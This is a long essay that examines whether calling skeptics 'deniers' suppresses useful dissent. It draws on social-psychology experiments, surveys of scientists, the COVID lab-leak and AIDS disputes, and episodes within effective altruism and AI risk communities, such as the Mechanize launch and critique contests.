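Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains Nemeth's own account of two experiments. In one, groups of four people, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They could choose among eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". All participants favored less than $150,000. The researchers controlled the messages so that each participant saw two people agree with them. In some groups the fourth person agreed too. In others the fourth person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had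 asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The devil's advocate was supposed to make participants question their view but seems to have made them surer of it.

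One possible reason is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied what participants knew in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member secretly worked for the experimenters and typed comments from a script. In one condition, this person played a sincere dissenter. In the other three, they played a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what they argued, or known to match it. Afterwards, the participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

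People produced more solutions, and more creative ones, with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates. It made no difference what they thought the devil's advocate believed. The most telling comparison is with the advocate who was known to agree with the script. That advocate held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, but had been asked by the experimenter to argue. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because there is no point trying to change that person's mind, and that someone playing a part doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter.

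If dissent is more persuasive when it takes courage, calling skeptics "deniers" could lead colleagues who are still listening to take those who keep disagreeing more seriously, because they have shown that they mean it. But the experiments didn't vary how hard it was to dissent, and people who mean what they say can still be wrong. A community that hears only from critics willing to put up with insults may be hearing from the most stubborn ones rather than the best informed.

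These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone reached the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a more creative solution isn't necessarily a better one, and that reading a stranger's opinion differs from arguing with someone face to face. They also cite reviews that found devil's advocates do improve group decisions. That doesn't contradict Nemeth, because an assigned critic could be better than none and still worse than a real one. When an AI risk community holds a debate with a member playing the skeptic, the danger is that everyone leaves feeling they have heard the other side.

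From 1587 until it abolished the traditional post in 1983, the Catholic Church used official devil's advocates to argue against candidates for sainthood. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a real critic to make the case against her, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that hearing it led to closer scrutiny of the evidence. An AI risk community could also invite its harshest critics to make their case, though they may be less inclined to accept if its members have spent years calling them deniers.

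A group may not need many dissenters. In the pilot experiment, groups in which one member disagreed with the other two chose the right candidate 44% of the time, and groups in which all three disagreed did so 43% of the time. Nemeth argues similarly in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger can free the others to think even if the challenger is wrong. If so, the damage a label does depends on how many dissenters a group has left. A forum with thousands of readers could lose half its skeptics and still hear most of their arguments, but a grant panel of four may have only one skeptic.

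## How dissenters fare in scientific fields

The students who argued about pilots were strangers, and none of them risked a career by disagreeing. Scientists depend for decades on colleagues who review their papers and grant applications. Research on scientists can show whether people with that much at stake hide their doubts, but it can't isolate the effect of a single word like "denier."

### What psychology professors keep to themselves

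For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first asked 41 scholars which research conclusions were taboo and chose ten from the answers. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 American universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it.

The ten statements included that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution, that transgender identity sometimes results from social influence, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each statement was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view of it in a professional setting, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

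The professors had no private consensus on the ten statements. For every statement, at least one professor was completely sure it was true and another was completely sure it was false. On six of them, the average belief was within about ten points of the midpoint. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the statements.

People who believed a statement were usually more reluctant to discuss it than people who didn't, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, which people who disbelieved it were more reluctant to discuss (a correlation of -0.56). In both cases, the more reluctant people were those whose view was likely to offend their colleagues.

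Anyone who judges opinion in psychology by what people say at conferences will therefore probably underestimate support for the taboo views. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't ask professors what they thought their colleagues believed. The survey also doesn't show which statements are true, so it can't show whether professors who stayed silent were withholding good evidence or bad.

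Professors rated their risk of being stigmatized or called pejorative names if they shared their views openly at 53 out of 100, and their risk of being fired at 18. But when asked how they would treat a scholar who gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or gender gaps, their average support was 10 for publicly using words like "bigot" and 93 for ordinary scientific criticism.

Professors may overestimate how many colleagues would call them names, but they may still be right to worry about the few who would. If one psychologist in 20 would do so, a speaker facing an audience of 100 psychologists can expect five of them. Skeptics in an AI risk community could face the same problem even if most members dislike the word "denier".

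Job security made no visible difference to professors' reluctance to speak. On an overall measure of reluctance, the 312 professors who probably had tenure averaged 40.0, and the 107 others averaged 40.6. If people kept quiet mainly to protect their income, tenured professors should have been more willing to speak. Clark and colleagues point out that tenure doesn't protect against ostracism or insults, which professors feared more than dismissal. This is some of the best evidence against the view that money matters more than reputation. But an AI safety researcher on a one-year grant has less job security than most untenured professors at leading universities, so money could matter more in AI risk communities.

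The survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and the people who censor themselves most may have ignored it or given safe answers. Opinions about race and sex carry a moral charge that forecasts about AI usually don't, so a professor who expects to be called a racist has more to fear than Ruth does.

### Censorship with good intentions

Clark, Jussim and colleagues argue in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) that scientists who suppress an idea often mean well. They define censorship as trying to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality, including through informal punishments such as ostracism. People may censor ideas to protect their reputation, save a colleague from a damaging controversy, or protect the public from harm. Yampolskiy's case for calling out denial rests on this last motive.

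In a national survey cited by the article, 34% of faculty at American four-year colleges and universities said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. 91% said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media. That last figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes people who might only hold back an opinion on social media.

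The article is a perspective, which means it argues for a position, and it says that many of its 39 authors are worried about growing censorship in science. Its authors include Joshi, Pinker and Michael Macy, one of the researchers behind the wine-tasting experiment, so the article isn't independent support for their earlier arguments. But the authors accept that censorship may sometimes do more good than harm, and say that nobody has properly measured the good or the harm.

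Censorship is hard to tell apart from fair criticism. In one study, ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Any one of these rejections would have looked fair, and only the comparison exposed the double standard. Scientists with bad papers may also sincerely mistake fair criticism for censorship.

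If a colleague tells Ruth that her evidence is thin, she can look for bias by checking how much evidence the colleague demands from someone who says the date should be earlier. The criticism alone doesn't show whether the colleague is biased.

### When a star dies

People can also stay out of a field without anyone criticizing them. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still doing research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

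After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, which made up for the loss within five years.

The increase came from highly cited papers. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers, and about 13% more that ranked between the 75th and 95th percentiles. Their output of papers with below-average citations showed no clear change.

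Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from other areas. They seldom overturned what the star had established, so the study is better evidence that fields miss useful contributions than that they preserve errors. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote less about their previous subjects.

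Few of the 452 stars held posts that would have let them block outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. The star's fame mattered more. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, and by about 4% after the death of one with fewer. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist.

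This is gatekeeping by status, and it doesn't require a label. The outsiders had not yet said anything that would have led others to label them. The data cover papers and grants, not insults, so labels could have played some part. But a label should still have an effect after a star dies, because the colleagues who use it are still there. Those colleagues can also have influence of their own. Where several of a star's collaborators had served on grant panels, the data showed no sign of an increase in newcomers after the star died, although this comparison is imprecise and only a correlation.

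AI forecasting has its own stars, such as Ajeya Cotra. An economist with a better way to predict AI progress may never try it because competing with a widely trusted forecaster seems pointless. The community would then lose that contribution even if nobody had ever used the word "denier".

### A hypothesis called a conspiracy theory

In February 2020, when COVID-19 had been known for less than two months, 27 scientists published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They expressed solidarity with health workers in China and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The zoologist Peter Daszak had organized the letter. His organization had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion, and the signers had not disclosed the connection. The journal later added a statement of competing interests, according to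 Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter*.

The phrase "conspiracy theories" covered very different possibilities: that someone built the virus as a weapon, that researchers modified a virus that then escaped, or that a worker caught a natural virus while studying it. The last two would be accidents, which don't require a conspiracy, although covering one up might.

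Several people on one side of the dispute over Covid's origins have said that the label discouraged inquiry. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, told British members of Parliament that other scientists had called people who raised the possibility of a lab leak "anti-scientific" conspiracy theorists (Times Higher Education, *Researchers raising Covid lab leak theory 'branded anti-science'*, 2021). According to a later letter to *The Lancet*, quoted by The Blaze, a conservative news site, the original letter had a "silencing effect" on scientists and science journalists.

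Private messages provide more direct evidence. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", a widely read paper published in March 2020, argued against a laboratory origin. Senator Rand Paul's office has released Slack messages between the paper's authors. On May 23, 2020, one of them, Eddie Holmes, worried about a proposal that he thought amounted to hundreds of thousands of risky experiments on viruses that might infect humans. He wrote that this was surely "an unacceptable risk" even if the pandemic hadn't started in a laboratory, but he wasn't sure how to say so "without encouraging the lab escape crowd". His co-author Kristian Andersen replied, "Exactly - that's why I haven't said anything".

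This exchange is an example of lumping. Both men had a warning about laboratory safety that didn't depend on where the virus came from, but hesitated to give it because it might help people they disagreed with. The evidence is unusually clear because people who censor themselves seldom write down why. However, it is only one exchange in a private chat, and Holmes added that he would think about how to raise the issue.

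The authors also thought a leak was more likely than the word "conspiracy" suggests. *Featured Files* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2026) reports that Andersen put the odds at 30% and Holmes at 20%, later 10%. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, presents this as a contradiction of what they said in public. Paul, who chairs the committee, is hardly neutral. *Proximal Origin* authors denied that officials had pressured them and accused critics of "selective quoting from private discussions" in an article published by the University of Sydney (2025), a year before this release.

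Scientists can also honestly change their minds. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fauci dismissed lab leak theory even as advisers privately doubted*, Andersen called a laboratory origin "so friggin' likely" around the start of February 2020, before the group finished its analysis. But other scientists were calling the idea a conspiracy theory, and even a 10% chance of it being true is far too high for that label.

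The laboratory-accident hypothesis became respectable about 15 months after the *Lancet* letter, when 18 researchers wrote in a letter to *Science* that an accident and a natural origin "both remain viable" (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Investigate the origins of COVID-19*). They complained that a joint study by China and the World Health Organization had called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" while giving it only four of 313 pages. Taking the hypothesis seriously helped produce better evidence against it. One of the 18, Michael Worobey, later led a study that found the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, which supports a natural origin.

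The label was one of several obstacles, and probably not the main one. The Chinese half of the joint team had collected and summarized the data for the study, and Bloom and colleagues were still asking laboratories and health agencies to open their records. President Trump's support for the hypothesis also made many scientists wary of it. These obstacles would have remained even if the 27 signers had written "unproven claims" instead of "conspiracy theories".

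The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Komesaroff and Dwyer (2023), in *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science*, say that genetic analysis has clearly refuted deliberate engineering and that detailed investigations found no evidence of a laboratory leak. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, considers the origin unknown and argues that scientists lost public trust by dismissing a leak too early and then denying that they had done so. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported that the argument revived in July 2026 with the release of diaries that Anthony Fauci kept during the pandemic, when he was a leading American health official.

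So far, then, Chan and her allies have not been vindicated. But the *Lancet* letter was wrong to use the label even if the virus came from an animal, because nobody had enough evidence to justify it in February 2020.

### Dissenters who were wrong about AIDS

In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist known for work on cancer genes, argued that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. In 1988 *Science* published his case alongside a reply from researchers who disagreed.

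Duesberg came to blame AIDS on recreational drugs, among other things. People with hemophilia provided a good test of this claim, because many had caught HIV from contaminated blood products while others had not. By the early 1990s, British patients with severe hemophilia and HIV were dying at about ten times the rate of those without the virus. From 1996, combinations of drugs that suppress HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. After that, researchers had good reason to stop answering Duesberg, because they had examined his claim and it had failed.

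President Mbeki of South Africa reopened the question in 2000 by inviting Duesberg and other dissenters to join an advisory panel on AIDS. Thousands of scientists signed a declaration that the evidence for HIV as the cause was overwhelming. The government still limited nevirapine, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, to a small number of sites until the country's highest court ordered wider access in 2002. The estimate of 330,000 avoidable deaths from 2000 to 2005 comes from researchers who compared the treatment South Africa provided with what it could feasibly have provided, using Botswana and Namibia as a guide. They also estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented.

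This is the strongest case for ignoring some dissenters, but it isn't a strong case for labeling them. Duesberg already had a poor reputation among AIDS researchers by 2000, but Mbeki consulted him anyway, and the reputation may even have helped Duesberg. In a letter to world leaders that April, Mbeki compared the pressure to shun the dissenters to apartheid, when the government banned quoting certain people, and warned of a return to burning heretics. He seems to have treated their rejection as a reason to hear them out.

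The two cases differ mainly in timing. AIDS researchers stopped listening to dissenters after more than a decade of evidence, whereas the *Lancet* signers condemned the COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis before anyone could investigate it. Doubts about extinction from AI are more like the lab-leak hypothesis, because no test has yet settled them.

### Heretics nobody remembers

People who defend an unpopular idea often make a milder form of Mbeki's mistake. They point out that colleagues also scorned Galileo, but they are choosing their example from the dissenters who turned out to be right.

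Suppose 1,000 scientists reject the consensus in their fields, and 50 of them are right. Historians remember 25 of those 50, because their ideas won, and 10 of the 950 who were wrong, because they did something spectacular. In that case, 25 of the 35 famous dissenters, or about 71%, were right, compared with 5% of all dissenters. A reader who knows only the famous ones will greatly overestimate how likely a dissenter is to be right.

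This is survivorship bias, and it can also make dissenters look worse than they are. If some of the 50 dissenters gave up before anyone confirmed their ideas, they may still be on record as wrong. People who defend labels like "denier" can also choose their examples, and AIDS and tobacco support their case best.

To get a fair sample, researchers would have to choose it before anyone knew who was right. They could collect every paper disputing an accepted view that was submitted to a group of journals in one year, including rejected ones. Experts would rate how strong each argument looked on the evidence available at the time. The researchers would record which dissenters were called names and which met only ordinary criticism, then check 10 or 20 years later who had been right.

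Researchers could then compare claims that had looked equally strong. If correct claims took nine years to win acceptance when people had labeled their authors and four years when they hadn't, that would suggest the label caused a delay. The researchers would also need to check how long wrong claims misled people, since labeling might shorten that time. They would need anonymous surveys to find people who had doubts but never submitted anything.

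Most journals don't publish their reviews of rejected papers, which such a study would need. Clark and colleagues know of only one that does, *Meta-Psychology*, and in their 2023 article they ask others to follow. They also suggest a quicker test, submitting papers with identical methods and opposite results. For AI risk, researchers could send reviewers two versions of the same forecasting study, one estimating a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 30%. If reviewers complain about the sample size only when the answer is 5%, they are applying a double standard. To test the label itself, the researchers could add a comment calling the author a "denier" to half the copies.

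The audit would work even for estimates of extinction, because auditors can spot a double standard without knowing the right answer. The longer study would not work for these estimates and would have to use forecasts whose dates have passed.

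## How AI risk communities treat their own dissenters

The survey of psychology professors didn't include a question about what they thought their colleagues believed, so it couldn't show whether they were keeping quiet among people who secretly agreed with them. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, asked members of two communities that worry about AI what they thought others in their community believed.

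### What members think other members think

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports answers from about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. The company recruited them with posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Respondents rated how much they agreed with various statements, then estimated how much their community agreed.

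*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also misjudged what colleagues thought about research that makes AI more capable. The researchers generally disagreed with the statements that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals" and that nobody should do alignment research that could advance capabilities. However, they expected the community to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

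The effective altruists overestimated how promising their community considered AI risk itself as a cause. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.84 on average but predicted that the community would rate it 4.43. Some of this gap arises because AE Studio left technical alignment researchers out of the effective altruism survey, while respondents were probably picturing a community that included them. But even if everyone left out would have rated AI risk a 5, they would have to make up about half the community to raise the average to 4.43.

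These respondents underestimated how many people shared their views. AE Studio calls this a false consensus effect, but that term usually means overestimating how many do. The mistake is closer to pluralistic ignorance, the misjudging of majority opinion that Lewandowsky and his co-authors suspected among climate scientists.

This kind of mistake can keep people quiet even when nobody would punish them. Suppose each of Ruth's four colleagues independently has a 60% chance of privately agreeing with her that the 28-month date is too early. The chance that she is alone is then under 3%. But if she thinks each has only a 20% chance of agreeing, she will estimate that chance at 41%, and may not risk speaking up. If her colleagues reason the same way, all five can keep citing a date that most of them doubt.

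The surveys didn't ask whether anyone had kept quiet, so they can't show that fear caused the misjudgments. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to write about it, and a forum full of their posts would make that view seem more common than it is. Respondents may also have inferred each other's opinions from where funding went. AE Studio noticed that funding for different causes matched effective altruists' predictions of each other's views more closely than their actual views. Alignment researchers were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favored, perhaps because people's jobs and papers make those preferences easy to see.

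Some alignment researchers also wrote that their field was insular, relied too much on a few leading thinkers, and lacked ways to correct itself. AE Studio had a language model summarize the comments and then chose its own highlights, so it is unclear how many people shared these worries.

AI has advanced so much since 2024 that people's forecasts, and their guesses about colleagues' forecasts, have probably changed. AE Studio recommends regularly asking communities for both. This would be cheap, since donations for the alignment survey came to about $3,700.

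### Twenty-eight versions of a paper

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released *Democratising Risk*, a paper criticizing the most influential approach to studying existential risk. They argued that the approach lacked rigor and built its users' values into its conclusions. Cremer wrote a forum post with the same title about what happened before publication (Cremer, 2021).

More than 20 people had reviewed the paper by its 28th version. Cremer and Kemp had picked about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many reviewers engaged carefully with the arguments, but others accused the pair of bad intentions. Some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that criticizing central figures would cost them money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer didn't know whether the fear was justified. The two lost friends, collaborators and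 mentors over the paper. Other effective altruists thanked them in private. Some said they had independently reached the same conclusions but did not want their names connected with those conclusions.

Those silent supporters are good evidence of self-censorship, although Cremer is our only source for them. They preferred to stay anonymous even though they could see that two people had already taken the risk.

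The funders' replies were friendlier than the senior scholars had expected. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, apologized for what the pair had been through and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, also expressed interest in paying for critiques. If the funders meant what they said, the scholars who urged silence had misjudged them, much as alignment researchers misjudged each other. But public promises are easy to make, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove that a funder had broken one.

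A reader called Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued because it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones). Rubi agreed that it would be a terrible sign if people lost funding for criticizing the dominant view, but thought it fair for them to lose funding for criticizing it badly. Cremer complained that reviewers demanded far more proof from the paper than from orthodox work. The field had adopted differential technological development, for example, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Both could be right, since a weak paper can still face a double standard.

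One of the paper's supporters then found it suspicious that Rubi was posting from an unfamiliar account, and mentioned a senior researcher by name. The researcher denied any connection, and Rubi explained that this was their first post. The supporter was also anonymous, and said that disagreeing openly would probably ruin their chances of a job in the movement.

In their paper, Cremer and Kemp complained that the field often dismissed the option of stopping dangerous technologies, and one commenter took this to include AGI. In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. There is no evidence that the paper changed their minds, but colleagues who dismissed it in 2021 were rejecting an early version of an idea that many in their field would soon accept.

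### Apologizing for doubt

People with doubts can also protect themselves by denying that they are skeptics. Salvaggio (2025) writes in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that people who question claims about AI in policy and legal discussions apologize for sounding like skeptics and insist that they are not. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, thinks this "seems to buy credibility" by showing loyalty to the group.

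Critics can help their case by first saying that they aren't skeptics. If Ruth says, "I'm no skeptic, but these release dates are wrong," her listeners know that she isn't dismissing the whole danger, so they are less likely to lump her in with people who do. But someone who does doubt the danger could find the same mistake and would have to lie to get the same hearing.

Salvaggio doesn't identify the meetings or estimate how often people apologized. As a skeptic who likens these conferences to someone else's church service, Salvaggio may also be quick to see rituals, but describes the AI risk community as well-meaning experts rather than frauds. The article's view of AI as "hopelessly stupid" has aged badly, but that is no reason to doubt what Salvaggio heard people say.

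In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declared continued support for effective altruism. One of the movement's early followers replied that they no longer felt any affinity with it. They said that members made token efforts to invite criticism and then felt entitled to ignore it elsewhere, and that there was often an impulse to "degrade or humiliate" people who doubted AGI was near.

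The same person put the probability of AGI by 2030 at well under 0.1%, and wrote that talking to people who expected it within two years felt like talking to someone with mania or psychosis. AI's progress in 2025 and 2026 makes that estimate look wildly overconfident. The dissenter may still have been treated badly, but the comparison to mania or psychosis also dismissed opponents without answering their arguments.

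### The founders of Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of its cofounders, announced Mechanize, a startup that aimed to automate all work, with two other researchers from Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil were about to leave.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) also quotes a user who thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more capable AI. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) reports that an Epoch director complained publicly and that people feared for Epoch's reputation.

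Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that slowing down AI had become a "sacred" value there, and that some of the reactions resembled the behavior of a cult. Critics answered that they objected to the actions of Mechanize's founders, not their beliefs. One accused the founders of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up, but corrected the comment after another critic pointed out that the funders had aimed to understand AI trends. Barnett replied that no philanthropic money had gone into the company, and that it would make no meaningful use of tools or data from the founders' earlier jobs.

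Another commenter compared the founders to a lawyer who trains for years at an environmental charity and then takes a well-paid job with a timber company. The charity's supporters would be angry whatever the lawyer thought about forests.

The founders' earlier careers suggest that their conduct, rather than their views, was the main cause of the anger. For years, Barnett had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI. Shortly before the launch, one of the founders said in an Epoch video that AGI was 30 to 40 years away. Neither view had kept them from working at Epoch, and neither seems to have caused an outcry like the one over the company.

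But belief probably mattered too. Like Mechanize, Anthropic builds more capable AI and was founded by people with ties to effective altruism. One forum member feared that Mechanize would be another Anthropic. An Anthropic employee replied that Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize claimed no altruistic purpose. Members who accept this distinction judge similar conduct partly by the founders' intentions, which depend on what the founders believe about the danger. Anthropic's safety research may be another reason to treat the companies differently.

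The case of Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, is a clearer test of how people react to an opinion rather than to a new company, because he didn't join Mechanize. He wrote on X that he "selfishly" wanted his friends and family to benefit from faster AI progress. A forum member who thought he was leaving for Mechanize criticized him for this, then withdrew the comment after learning that he was staying. Others still objected to his putting the people close to him first. A defender answered that nobody would complain about Sevilla loving his family if he held different views on AI, which may be unfair to critics who sincerely believe in treating everyone's welfare equally.

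The dispute also led one forum member to argue that organizations should choose forecasters more carefully, because a job gives people skills and a reputation they can later use to speed up AI. Another replied that an organization that screened people this way would just get the forecasts it had selected for. Its average risk estimate would rise without any new evidence, just as a group's does when its doubters leave.

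The first commenter responded by proposing to welcome any belief but set rules about conduct, such as not leaving to found a company that speeds up AI. The other pointed out that people who see nothing wrong with founding such a company would refuse those terms. Most of them probably think the risk is low, so a rule about conduct can still filter out people with that belief.

The founders still got a hearing. One member called Elmore's message unreasonable. Another found Barnett's defense unpersuasive but asked readers not to downvote it below zero, because it deserved to be heard. In November 2025 the founders answered their critics in an essay on the company's website, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), and a member who liked it reposted it on the forum. Its title is unkind to the other side, but it makes a complaint that people can argue about.

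### Paying for criticism

These communities also pay people to disagree with them. In 2022 the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest awarded $120,000 in prizes across 31 of its 341 entries. One of the largest prizes, $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin for a review that challenged central assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world. The forecast was an important target because so many people defer to Cotra. The review left one judge less convinced by the part of the forecast that relies on how much computation evolution needed to produce intelligence.

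One forum member counted only four winning entries that criticized effective altruism itself. The rest had narrower targets, which fits the anonymous critics' complaint that members welcome shallow criticism more than deep criticism. But a careful review of one influential forecast may do more to correct errors than a sweeping attack on the movement. The judges also gave an honorable mention to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. In it, he praised the organizers for paying for public criticism and asked readers to notice which kinds the announcement discouraged.

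A judge who read 170 of the entries found that most made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge thought this could be because the movement doesn't respond to its critics, the critics don't read each other, or only a few basic objections exist. The judge also thought fundamental criticism works slowly. It makes a reader a little more likely to notice a problem the next time it comes up, and after about three years the reader has changed without remembering why. If so, asking people right after a contest whether they had changed their minds would miss much of the criticism's effect.

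Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes it as a successor to a competition by the now-defunct Future Fund. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and six prizes totaling $225,000. One $50,000 prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. A $37,500 prize went to an essay arguing that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its makers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default.

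Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a forecasting tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's prize money. A funder that wanted to punish doubt would be unlikely to do this. The long-term grants matter more than the prizes, which averaged about $1,700 per entry. A contest can reward people who already have doubts, but few people can afford to spend years looking for errors in the hope of winning a prize.

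It is less clear whether the essays changed any estimates. When a forum member asked, someone from Open Philanthropy replied that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views very much overall. The judges had chosen good challenges, and a good challenge can still be wrong, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But another reader complained that nobody outside could tell which points the judges had accepted and which they had rejected, so most of the work would go to waste. Each judge could have shown other people what to check by publishing an estimate from before and after reading the essays, with the reason for any change, such as "12% before, 11% after, because of the argument about markets."

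The prizes upset one forum member, who thought they made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI just when the problem was most urgent. The complaint wasn't about any mistake in the essays. A foundation that actually lowered its estimate of AI risk could expect more complaints like this, which might tempt it to do so quietly.

Critics can also win approval outside contests. "Doing EA Better", a long anonymous critique from 2023, has 261 points on the EA Forum, and a post calling for an independent investigation into whether leading figures knew about the fraud at FTX has 322. These are high scores for posts that accuse the community's leaders of serious failings. However, both posts are about how the movement runs itself, and neither is about whether it overestimates the danger from AI. Votes on the forum are anonymous, so the scores may include votes from people who agree with a critic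 but wouldn't say so under their own names.

### What a community refuses to discuss

In response to the criticism that effective altruists dismiss dissent, a forum commenter made the familiar argument that every intellectual community ignores some claims. Biologists, for instance, don't spend their time on religious alternatives to evolution. The commenter added that people seldom think their own ideas deserve to be ignored, so they will feel unfairly dismissed whether or not they have been.

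Cremer and the commenter who no longer felt any affinity with effective altruism both felt that people had dismissed them unreasonably, and they would feel the same if one of them were right and the other wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on testimony alone, but it doesn't mean that a community is right about which claims to ignore.

Contests provide some evidence about which claims a community is willing to discuss. Open Philanthropy awarded $37,500 to an essay that puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, so that claim is clearly open for discussion. To find out whether a community ignores too much, someone could list 200 claims that its members refused to discuss in 2021 and check how many they took seriously five years later. A count of 40 would mean they had been ignoring too much, while a count of two would mean they had missed little.

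### "Traitor" instead of "denier"

Nobody quoted in these episodes calls anyone a "denier". The closest example is a forum member's comment that Mechanize's founders "actively deny" that misaligned AI is a concern. Someone may have used the word elsewhere in these long threads, but people more often used "traitor", "sellout", "polemical" or "cult".

One likely reason is that "denier" suits outsiders, such as the journalists and commentators Rosenberg and Mounk had in mind, while "traitor" makes sense only for someone who used to be on the same side. One of Barnett's defenders argued that he couldn't have betrayed a position he had publicly disputed for years.

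Ruth is an insider too, so if her colleagues turned against her, they would probably question her loyalty or reasoning before they called her a denier. Banning the word would have changed little for Cremer, Barnett or Sevilla, and might not help her much either.

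## Which AI risk estimates proved wrong and who corrected them

The date in Ruth's timeline model is invented, but members of the AI risk community have published many real forecasts, and some of the dates they predicted have passed. If words like "denier" protect alarming estimates, forecasts that predicted dangerous technology too early should have gone uncorrected for longer than forecasts that predicted it too late. The record is too short to settle this, but it contains mistakes of both kinds, and we can usually tell who noticed them.

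### Nanotechnology by 2010

In 1999, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would lead to human extinction unless someone built a superintelligent AI first. In 2001 he predicted that his small team would create an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

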